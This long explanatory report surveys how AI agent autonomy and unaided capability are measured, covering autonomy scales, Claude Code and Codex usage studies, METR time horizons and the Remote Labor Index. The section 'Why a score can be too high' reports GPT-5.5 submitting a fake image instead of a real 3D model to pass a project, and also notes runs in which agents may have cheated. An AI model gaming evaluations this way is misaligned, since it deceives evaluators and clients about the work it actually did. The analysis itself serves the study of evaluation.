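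Other studies of Moltbook also give reason to doubt that irregular timing indicates human influence. *Form Without Function* (2026) classed 99 of the 100 most active agents as irregular, but they typically posted or commented again within four minutes, which strongly suggests automation. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents every 20 minutes and restarted some sessions by hand after technical problems. Such restarts disrupt an agent's timing without anyone telling the agent what to write.

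Regular timing does not rule out human direction either, since an operator can write instructions that an agent follows at every heartbeat. Li found four accounts that together wrote 32% of the comments in the initial period. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which Li interprets as a sign of a coordinated bot farm.

Li's main check used an interruption in which a security breach took the site offline and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-influenced agents returned first. But Li also writes that regular agents needed no reconnection and resumed first. The 36.9% does not match the 54.8% given for irregular authors, and the stated shutdown and restart times are about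 68 hours apart, not 44. Li worked under extreme time pressure with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. Even if human-influenced agents did return first, their owners may simply have been more attentive, and an owner who reconnects an agent quickly has not necessarily told it what to post.

The decline of the themes after the restart is also weak evidence. Li attributes posts about "my human" to the site's instructions, yet they fell 3.9-fold, more than posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency. The novelty may simply have worn off.

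The security flaw and the doubtful origins of the themes are good reasons not to treat Moltbook's most famous posts as evidence of what agents do unprompted. The 54.8% figure is much weaker evidence. It is the share of frequent posters whose timing was irregular, but Shambaugh cites it as the share of activity that came from "humans masquerading as bots", while noting that it may include people who only prompted agents.

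### Records that can settle a dispute

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | Problem in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts | Whether a person asked for the act | Amazon's statement omits the engineers' request to Kiro |
| Standing instructions and their edit history | Whether someone encouraged such acts in advance | MJ Rathbun's operator cannot date important lines |
| Tool logs | What the agent did, in what order, and what it had just read | Shambaugh had only public activity on GitHub |
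| Timing | Whether a person could have done the work by hand | Moltbook's post times do not reveal operators' messages |
| Account access | Who else could act under the agent's name | Moltbook's flaw let people post as any agent |

Full prompts and tool logs are most useful together, because an investigator can then see whether an order came before the act. Copies held by someone other than the operator are better evidence, because an operator facing blame can delete a message or rewrite a file. The company that runs the model may have a copy, since a harness typically sends the model its standing instructions along with the conversation. If the operator switches between companies, as MJ Rathbun's did, each company may have only part of the record.

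### How people assign blame when they know the facts

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a fictional story that made clear what a user and an AI system had each done to contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants then rated how far each had caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100.

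| Version of the story | User's average rating | AI's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

Who chose the method made a large difference, but whether the AI also chose the goal did not significantly affect its rating. In the Amazon case, people would therefore probably judge an order to delete the environment very differently from an order to fix a fault, so the missing request to Kiro would matter to public opinion as well as to engineers.

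Participants treated people and AI systems differently. When an AI in the story asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack, the person's rating rose to about 92, while the AI's was below 30. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests lowered the user's rating but left the AI's largely unchanged.

The user's rating also depended on how the story described the AI. When Carro and Lagnado described it as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's rating fell from 51 to 25, even though the user still asked only for money. These ratings are opinions about one invented crime, so they cannot establish who was responsible for a real incident. But they suggest that a company could change how much blame its users receive just by describing its product in more detail.

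## How is the autonomy given to an AI agent measured?

After a single incident, investigators can look for prompts and logs that show who directed what. Researchers comparing many agents, or following one product over several months, need a measure that doesn't require investigating every case. Most such measures concern the autonomy granted to an agent. Researchers may place the agent on a numbered scale, read the code of its harness, or count the actions of users and agents in everyday work.

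### Levels of automation before AI agents

Numbered scales of automation are much older than language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels for dividing control of undersea robots between a person and a computer. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 5, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

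Sheridan and Verplank wrote the list for a single decision, but later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) object that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is small enough. They also doubt that the levels form a true order. A computer that offers the person a shortlist ranks low, but it has a lot of power if the person can't see which options it left out.

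Their most useful objection is that "autonomy" has two meanings, managing without help and being free from control. A machine that can do a whole job without help but acts only on command is autonomous only in the first sense. This distinction is close to the one between capability and granted autonomy, and one number cannot express both. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) had already made the scale more precise by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

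### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues designed their scale for AI agents and based it on the user's role while the agent works.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | User plans and leads the work, agent helps on request or offers suggestions | User controls everything, and the agent acts on its suggestions only with approval |
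| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both carry out tasks | User can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Agent plans and works for long periods, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | User can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Agent works alone until it needs a password, cannot continue or reaches a consequential step | User approves or refuses |
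| L5 | Observer | Agent makes every decision | User can read a log and switch the agent off |

At L3, where the user is a consultant, an agent might ask what the user wants from a report before writing it. An L4 agent would choose a format itself, such as a page of bullet points, and ask the user, as approver, to confirm the choice.

Feng and colleagues count any person or AI system that makes the initial request as the user, so in Cursor's browser project the planner agents were the users of the worker agents. A worker agent that consulted its planner at every step would have had low autonomy on this scale, even if no one at Cursor took part.

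Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's autonomy level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a person or another AI system helps it in the next round by approving or rejecting its actions. The helper does more each round until the agent reaches the target, and the agent's level depends on how much help it needed. An agent designed to run entirely alone would therefore receive a low level if it often failed. The level thus reflects capability as well as autonomy, although Feng and colleagues want to keep the two separate.

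### Epoch AI's automation levels

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, designed a scale to track how far AI research has been automated. Economists often study automation with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists more than sixty tasks at leading AI companies, such as watching a training run for faults, and rates how far current AI automates each one, from automation level 0 (AL0) to automation level 5 (AL5).

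| Level | Epoch AI's label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is sometimes handy for looking things up, finding ideas or polishing text, but people work as before |
| AL2 | Assists | AI noticeably speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person leads most of it and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
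| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI's researchers assigned the ratings using their own judgment and call them "quite subjective". Two careful raters could easily disagree about whether an agent did large parts of a task (AL3) or most of it (AL4).

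### One project on both scales

Suppose the shop with the invoicing program starts selling abroad, and its developer uses an agent to add invoices in euros and yen. One of the project's two parts is the currency conversion, for which the developer and the agent share a workspace where either can plan, write code or take over the other's work. The agent finishes this part alone, without needing the developer to step in.

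The developer starts an overnight run in which the agent lays out the new invoices. During the run, the developer can't send the agent messages and can only read its log or switch it off. By morning, the agent has added two decimal places to every yen amount, although yen prices have none, and has put the addresses in the wrong place. The developer keeps a few useful pieces and rewrites the rest.

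| Part of the project | User's role | Automation level |
|---|---|---|
| Currency conversion | Collaborator (L2) | AL5 |
| Invoice layout | Observer (L5) | AL2 |

The scales rank the two parts in opposite orders. Feng and colleagues' levels depend on how people designed the arrangement, so the layout run counts as highly autonomous even though it went badly. Epoch AI's levels depend on how much of the task the AI ended up doing, so the conversion gets the highest rating even though the developer could have taken over at any moment. Feng and colleagues' scale is better for judging what people allowed the AI to do, and Epoch AI's is better for judging how much work has passed to AI.

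A single level for the whole project would hide further differences. The developer chose the currencies and rounding rules without AI, so setting the goal is AL0. The developer also installed the finished version without AI. An average of AL2 or AL3 would describe neither the developer's choices nor the agent's work on the conversion, and a reader could not tell from it whether the AI helped decide what to build. Real projects often divide this unevenly. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions. Epoch AI reduces the problem by splitting up any task whose parts AI might automate at very different times.

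### Reading the harness

To place an agent on either scale, a rater has to know how people use it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to assess autonomy from the harness alone. They scored its orchestration code, which passes text between models, tools and users, without running the agent. This is inexpensive and avoids the risk that an agent does damage during a test.

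They scored the code for impact and oversight. Impact is what the agent could do with the actions and environment available to it. Oversight is how much people can watch and direct it. They tried the method on AutoGen, a free framework for building agents, and on ten applications that use it. The table shows the possible scores and the number of applications that received each.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
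|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only (0) | Preset tools (2) | Can run any code (8) |
| Impact: environment | Limited internet, memory or computing power (1) | Isolated from the machine it runs on (2) | Internet and the machine it runs on (7) |
| Oversight: orchestration | Fixed sequence (2) | Flexible, with a limit on exchanges (5) | No limit (3) |
| Oversight: human in the loop | Always consults a person (2) | Consults a person about when to stop (1) | Never consults a person (7) |
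| Oversight: observability | Displays or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) |

For most attributes, the rater looks for a particular setting. In AutoGen, for example, "human_input_mode" can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never". If the invoice agent ran on AutoGen with code execution on, no isolation and "human_input_mode" set to "never", it would score high on three attributes before anyone gave it a task.

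Scoring attributes separately shows differences that a single level would hide. GPT-Academic, one of the ten applications, can run any code and has access to the internet and its own machine, but it always consults a person. Dream Team, a software development tool, works in isolation and with a limited number of exchanges, but most of its agents consult nobody. Which is more autonomous depends on whether autonomy is judged by the damage an agent could do or by the attention it requires.

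Three researchers scored each application. Their overall agreement was fairly good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed much less about actions (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools, and about observability (0.47), because a log that helps a developer may not help an ordinary user.

Most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings, so the people who choose a framework's defaults can affect the autonomy of many agents that others build. One exception, Composio, consistently ran code outside the isolated environment.

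An agent's autonomy depends partly on things outside its code. Users build their own agents in AutoGen Studio, for example, so its autonomy depends on what they build. A person in the loop may also oversee very little, because the agent that talks to the user may be running many others without human input. Even an agent set to "always" ask for human input may continue without it after a delay, if its developer has given it an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions require approval. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but object that it misses the interaction between user and agent.

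Raters will learn less from inspecting a harness's code if harnesses start adapting to their users. *Hedwig* (2026) proposes a coding agent that learns from working with a developer when to check in and when to continue. The reasoning is that developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent, and may want strict oversight for some files and light oversight for others. A rater could learn from such a harness's code how the agent's autonomy changes, but not how much autonomy it has with a particular user.

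### Run length and number of actions

Usage records can show what users do with the settings they have. Anthropic's February 2026 study drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the API it could see only individual tool calls and could not join them into sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

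The study measured the length of each turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. Only the longest turns, about one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length. The number of users was rising quickly, and new users tend to give Claude less freedom, so their turns may have hidden some increase in turn length among established users.

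A run may be long only because the agent is slow. Anthropic sells a fast version of one model that produces text 2.5 times as quickly. If writing text filled a 45-minute run, the fast version would finish the same work in 18 minutes, with no change in what the user had allowed. An agent that divides a job among several helpers also finishes sooner, while one that gets stuck takes longer. Claude attributed 17% of users' interruptions to its being slow, hanging or doing too much. Run length also differs from the time horizon, which depends on how long a task would take a person.

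Researchers can avoid the problem of speed by counting actions, such as reading a file or running a command. In Anthropic's later study, each user prompt led to about ten actions on average. The average was about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, so the count varies with who makes the decisions.

However, the number of actions per prompt also reflects the quality of the instructions. Prompts from experts at the task led to about 12 actions and prompts from novices to about five. Anthropic judged expertise partly by how precisely users framed their directions. A long series of actions can therefore result from very good directions, and doesn't necessarily mean that the person gave few.

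### Why automatic approval and interruptions rise together

Anthropic also compared new and experienced users of Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so their greater use of automatic approval does not necessarily mean they supervised less.

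The two trends are compatible because users can stop a mistake in different ways. Suppose the invoice agent is about to delete the wrong file. A new user who approves each action refuses the request and has no need to interrupt the run. An experienced user who has switched on automatic approval notices the agent going to the wrong folder and stops it. Both users catch the mistake, but only the second is counted as interrupting the agent, and that user's session also counts as automatically approved.

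Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent and have not necessarily given up oversight. This is plausible, but the comparison has other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. They are also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who lost interest never reached that group, so the difference may partly reflect who kept using the product rather than what users learned.

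Product changes can also alter these figures. Since Anthropic made automatic checks the default in August 2026, a session without manual approval no longer shows that the user chose to give the agent more freedom.

### How often the agent stops to ask

An agent can also limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask a question. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), or clarify a vague request (13%).

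Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 7% of cases they had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, so an interruption does not always mean that the agent had gone wrong.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moment. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also gives relative rates, which can make these questions seem more common than they are. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, usually by sending a correction once the agent had finished its turn. Such corrections do not count as interruptions or shorten a run, so counting only interruptions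 would miss most of users' corrections.

### Other companies' agents

Anthropic's data on other companies' agents are less detailed. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls on the public API, 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic's check found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But some customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

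Claude scored groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. The scores are rough because Claude had no fixed criteria for them, but they show that an agent with little autonomy can still do risky work.

### Many agents at once

OpenAI published newer data on its coding agent, Codex, in June 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Use is much heavier inside OpenAI, where the top 1% of daily users regularly generate more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

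No single run has to be long to produce that total. Over a ten-hour working day, 60 hours of agent work means an average of six agents running at once. Even a user who did nothing but watch them would have only ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work. On measures based on single runs, ten parallel six-minute runs look less autonomous than one hour-long run, although the user may find them much harder to follow. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the product and a lot of shared knowledge about it, and Johnston and colleagues warn that the staff are not representative of other workplaces.

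OpenAI also estimated how long the tasks people give to AI would take a person. In May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users made at least one request for work estimated to take more than eight hours. A model made these estimates from transcripts, and OpenAI describes them as directional, not exact. They cover all the work users requested, whether or not the AI completed it.

### What a low number of interventions can mean

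Users may intervene rarely because the model is better, because they trust it more, or because they are not paying attention. Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask people how they supervise the agent, which helps to distinguish these explanations.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of the developers surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had requested (51%). The autonomy they reported giving varied much more between developers than between kinds of work, so a company's average may describe few of its users.

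Some people supervise an agent mainly by checking its finished work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that 52.3% of the software practitioners surveyed check the result once the agent has finished. Someone who does this carefully may never intervene during a run but still catch every serious fault. The interviews suggest that people step back as they grow more confident in an agent, and that time pressure also affects how closely they watch. None of the people interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) continuously followed an agent's full record of actions. Some cared mainly about the outcome, while others inspected the steps often to keep a sense of control.

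The number of interventions can also fall because the harness has changed. *Wink* (2026) describes an automated helper that detects when a coding agent departs from its instructions and redirects it. In a trial with working engineers, the helper significantly reduced the number of times they intervened per session. Software was now making some of the corrections, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the engineers trusted the agent more or paid less attention.

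To interpret a count of interventions, researchers need to know how many mistakes needed one. A user who intervenes three times may have caught every serious mistake or only a tenth of them. Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closer to providing this information than most, because they pair interventions with success rates. Success rose as interventions fell, which would be unlikely if people had merely stopped paying attention, but neither figure would reflect mistakes that both the users and Claude missed.

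## What can an AI system do without help?

How long an agent runs and how often people intervene mostly reflect how people choose to use it. To find out what the agent could do without help, researchers have to give it a task and let it work without intervening.

### Designing an unaided test

Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent can fix the shop's invoicing program, which charges sales tax twice, without help. They give every agent the same request and the same copy of the program. They decide which tools the agent can use, such as a command line but no internet access, and set a limit of perhaps two hours or $20 of model use. They also decide in advance how to score the result. For example, the repair might count as a success only if the program passes hidden tests, including tests of features that already worked. Once the agent starts, nobody answers its questions or corrects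 it, even if the run is going badly.

Researchers need to fix the scoring rule, the budget and the number of runs before a test begins, because changing them later can help the agent in ways the final score does not show. If they write the scoring rule after seeing the result, they can choose one that the agent happens to meet. If they extend the budget whenever an agent seems close to finishing, they are using human judgment to decide which runs deserve more effort. They also need to report every run, since repeated attempts make a lucky success more likely.

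METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, runs the best-known test of this kind. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how much work people do before, during and after an unaided run. Staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then start six independent runs on each task in a larger, separate set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process. Staff restart runs when the testing software breaks, but they don't advise the agent. Afterwards, software and staff flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review those runs and correct the scores.

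### METR's time horizon

METR reports an agent's result as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs to do tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR measures how long tasks take people by hiring professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR's original study paid them extra for speed or success, and counted an attempt as failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

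METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR says ordinary averages would be about 25% higher across its tasks. When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking the task for faults.

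The next step is to fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

In this formula, *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply the probability falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of *b* and *h* that best fit the agent's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%.

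Suppose a hypothetical agent has *b* = 0.7 and *h* = 16 hours. Each time the task doubles in length, the odds of success fall by a factor of exp(0.7), which is almost exactly two. The odds are even at 16 hours, and an 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the task length must be halved twice. This gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

| Length of task for a person | Agent's chance of success |
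|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

People cannot necessarily hand over every task shorter than 16 hours to an agent with a 16-hour horizon. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. The hypothetical agent would reach 98% only on tasks of about 20 minutes or less.

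The curve also averages over very different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Such an agent may therefore succeed every time or never when given the same two-hour task repeatedly.

### The November 2026 results

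In November 2026, METR published its latest results from testing public models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

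Time horizons used to grow more slowly. METR's original study in March 2025 found that they had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their report that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". To estimate a 50% horizon, researchers need tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes, and METR's earlier tests already had few tasks that the best agents failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version METR introduced in January 2026 took a person eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which left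 very few that could show the limit of its ability. According to Understanding AI, METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the estimate was very noisy. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

With so few informative tasks, the estimates also depend more on the statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models.

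The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Longer tasks can be hard enough for the best models to fail, but having several professionals spend weeks on each one is expensive. Cotra, who works at METR, had already noted that human completion times for long tasks were more often guessed than measured. Errors in those guesses lead to errors in the time horizon.

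Open-ended tasks are hard to score automatically, so people have to judge the results. In one of METR's tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model that can finish a week of programming may still be poor at deciding which program is worth writing. Newsroom America relates the gap to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. This method works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

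### How far to trust the horizons

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, rising by 28 to 47% when the analysis counted people's failed attempts as well as their successes. People who fail a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished it, so leaving them out makes the task seem shorter than it is.

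Other errors have the opposite effect. METR thinks its human times are probably longer than experts would need in their own jobs, because its testers, whom it compares to new employees or freelancers, have never seen the project before. According to ErnestScribbler, a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that error were the same for short and long tasks, it would change every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend could still be wrong if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

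Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, the assumption held fairly well except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Increasing a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Comparisons between recent models are less affected because their horizons are far above this range.

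The 80% horizons are less certain than the 50% horizons because they depend on the slope of the curve as well as its midpoint. If *b* were 1.4 in the invented example, the 50% horizon would still be 16 hours, but the 80% horizon would be about 8 hours. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% figures are off by a factor of about ten. It accepts METR's broad finding of rapid growth but argues that the data fit several paths for future progress.

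### The Remote Labor Index

METR's tasks mostly come from programming and related fields, while the Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI introduced the index in October 2025. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the job platform Upwork and include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis (新智元, 2026, *AI打工大排行*, in Chinese). The projects were worth more than $144,000 in total. Half took a professional 11.5 hours or less, but the average was 28.9 hours because some took far longer.

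The agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished work, such as a 3D model or a video. Human judges compare the agent's work with the version the client paid a professional freelancer to make, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equal in quality. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects that pass. There is no partial credit, so a nearly finished building plan with one unusable floor counts as a failure.

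Manus, the best agent at the launch, scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent's work was still unacceptable on more than half of the projects, but the top score had grown more than sixteenfold in about a year.

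These scores cannot be turned into time horizons. 新智元 reports that projects that take people longer are consistently harder for AI in programming, but not across the index's varied fields. An agent that can manage weeks of coding may fail to make a short animation, perhaps because it cannot judge whether a movement looks natural.

### Why a score can be too low

A poor harness can hide much of what a model can do. The clearest measured example is the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved harness, which roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench while the model and the test stayed the same. However, the agents had developed the harness on the same benchmark, so part of the gain may not carry over to other work.

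Changes to the testing software can also have little effect. METR's move from its own software, Vivaria, to an open framework called Inspect accounted for only a small share of the changes in its estimates. METR re-estimated horizons for 14 models and enlarged its set of tasks at the same time, yet most of the new values lay within the old confidence intervals.

An agent that runs out of money or time fails regardless of its ability, so METR checks that the model's text budget was large enough before accepting a result. In the July tests on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project and other models up to $50, because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text. All the agents had 24 hours and the same kind of specialised chip.

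The same tests used a harness with two agents. One did the work, and the other, a critic, acted as a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the instructions and sending back anything that fell short. This continued until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety believes this setup allowed extra spending to improve the work, since an agent with no critic may stop early and leave most of its budget unused. But Fable 5's result combined a new model, a new harness and a large budget, so its lead over Manus does not show how much each contributed. Its lead over the other models in July, which had the same kind of harness, is better evidence that the model itself is stronger.

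A narrow choice of tasks can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to general ability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of METR's original tasks between two and four hours long. There were only six such tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the article suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model for these contests because the skill could be dangerous.

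### Why a score can be too high

An agent may find a way to get a good score without doing the work. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing human judges with AI judges, adjusted to match human scores on older models. The AI judges ranked the new models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its true score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. The AI judges had trouble operating professional software, which also limited the agents they were judging.

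Leaked answers are harder to detect than a fake picture. If a model's training data contained the solution to a test task, the model may reproduce it without being able to solve a similar new task. Training can raise scores even if the answers never leak. *How to game the METR plot* found that METR's original study had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, and that the subjects of those tasks were public. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon by training it on the kinds of cybersecurity contests used in the study, even if the model improved very little at anything else. METR keeps some tasks private and has since enlarged the set, which makes this harder.

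The unusual clarity of the tasks probably has a larger effect in practice. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and usually a definite way to check the answer, while real work often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten expectations. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that SWE-bench counts as successes because they pass its tests. The maintainers rejected them for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

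Epoch AI tried to narrow this gap by testing models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the scoring criteria. A later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, and none reached the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. These findings are compatible with METR's results, because a model can do much of a task and still leave someone to find and finish the rest.

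Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the sharpest criticism of this kind. At 80% success, Naam's figures for METR's horizons are 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times Google's. But Naam's figures are extrapolated from Epoch AI's general index of AI capability rather than measured by METR for those models, and they rely on the 80% level, where METR's estimates are weakest. The ratios therefore combine a real difference between clean and messy work with errors in the extrapolation.

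### Does a harness written by people count as help?

A model cannot act without a harness, so if every human contribution to the harness counted as help, no agent could work unaided. Using a harness can be like using an office computer, which doesn't stop an employee from working alone in the ordinary sense. But a harness can also contain the solution to a particular problem, which makes it more like detailed notes from a colleague.

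A sensible test is whether people wrote the harness with the particular task in mind. METR adjusts its harness on practice tasks and then measures the agent on different ones, so the adjustments can improve how the agent works in general but cannot contain a plan for a test task. The critic in the Remote Labor Index wasn't designed for a particular task either. People designed the cycle of work and review, but the critic's only information about the task is the client's instructions, and it works the same way for a building plan as for a piece of music. Carlini's method of compiling most of the Linux kernel with GCC was designed for a particular task, since Carlini devised it during the project to get the agents past a specific obstacle.

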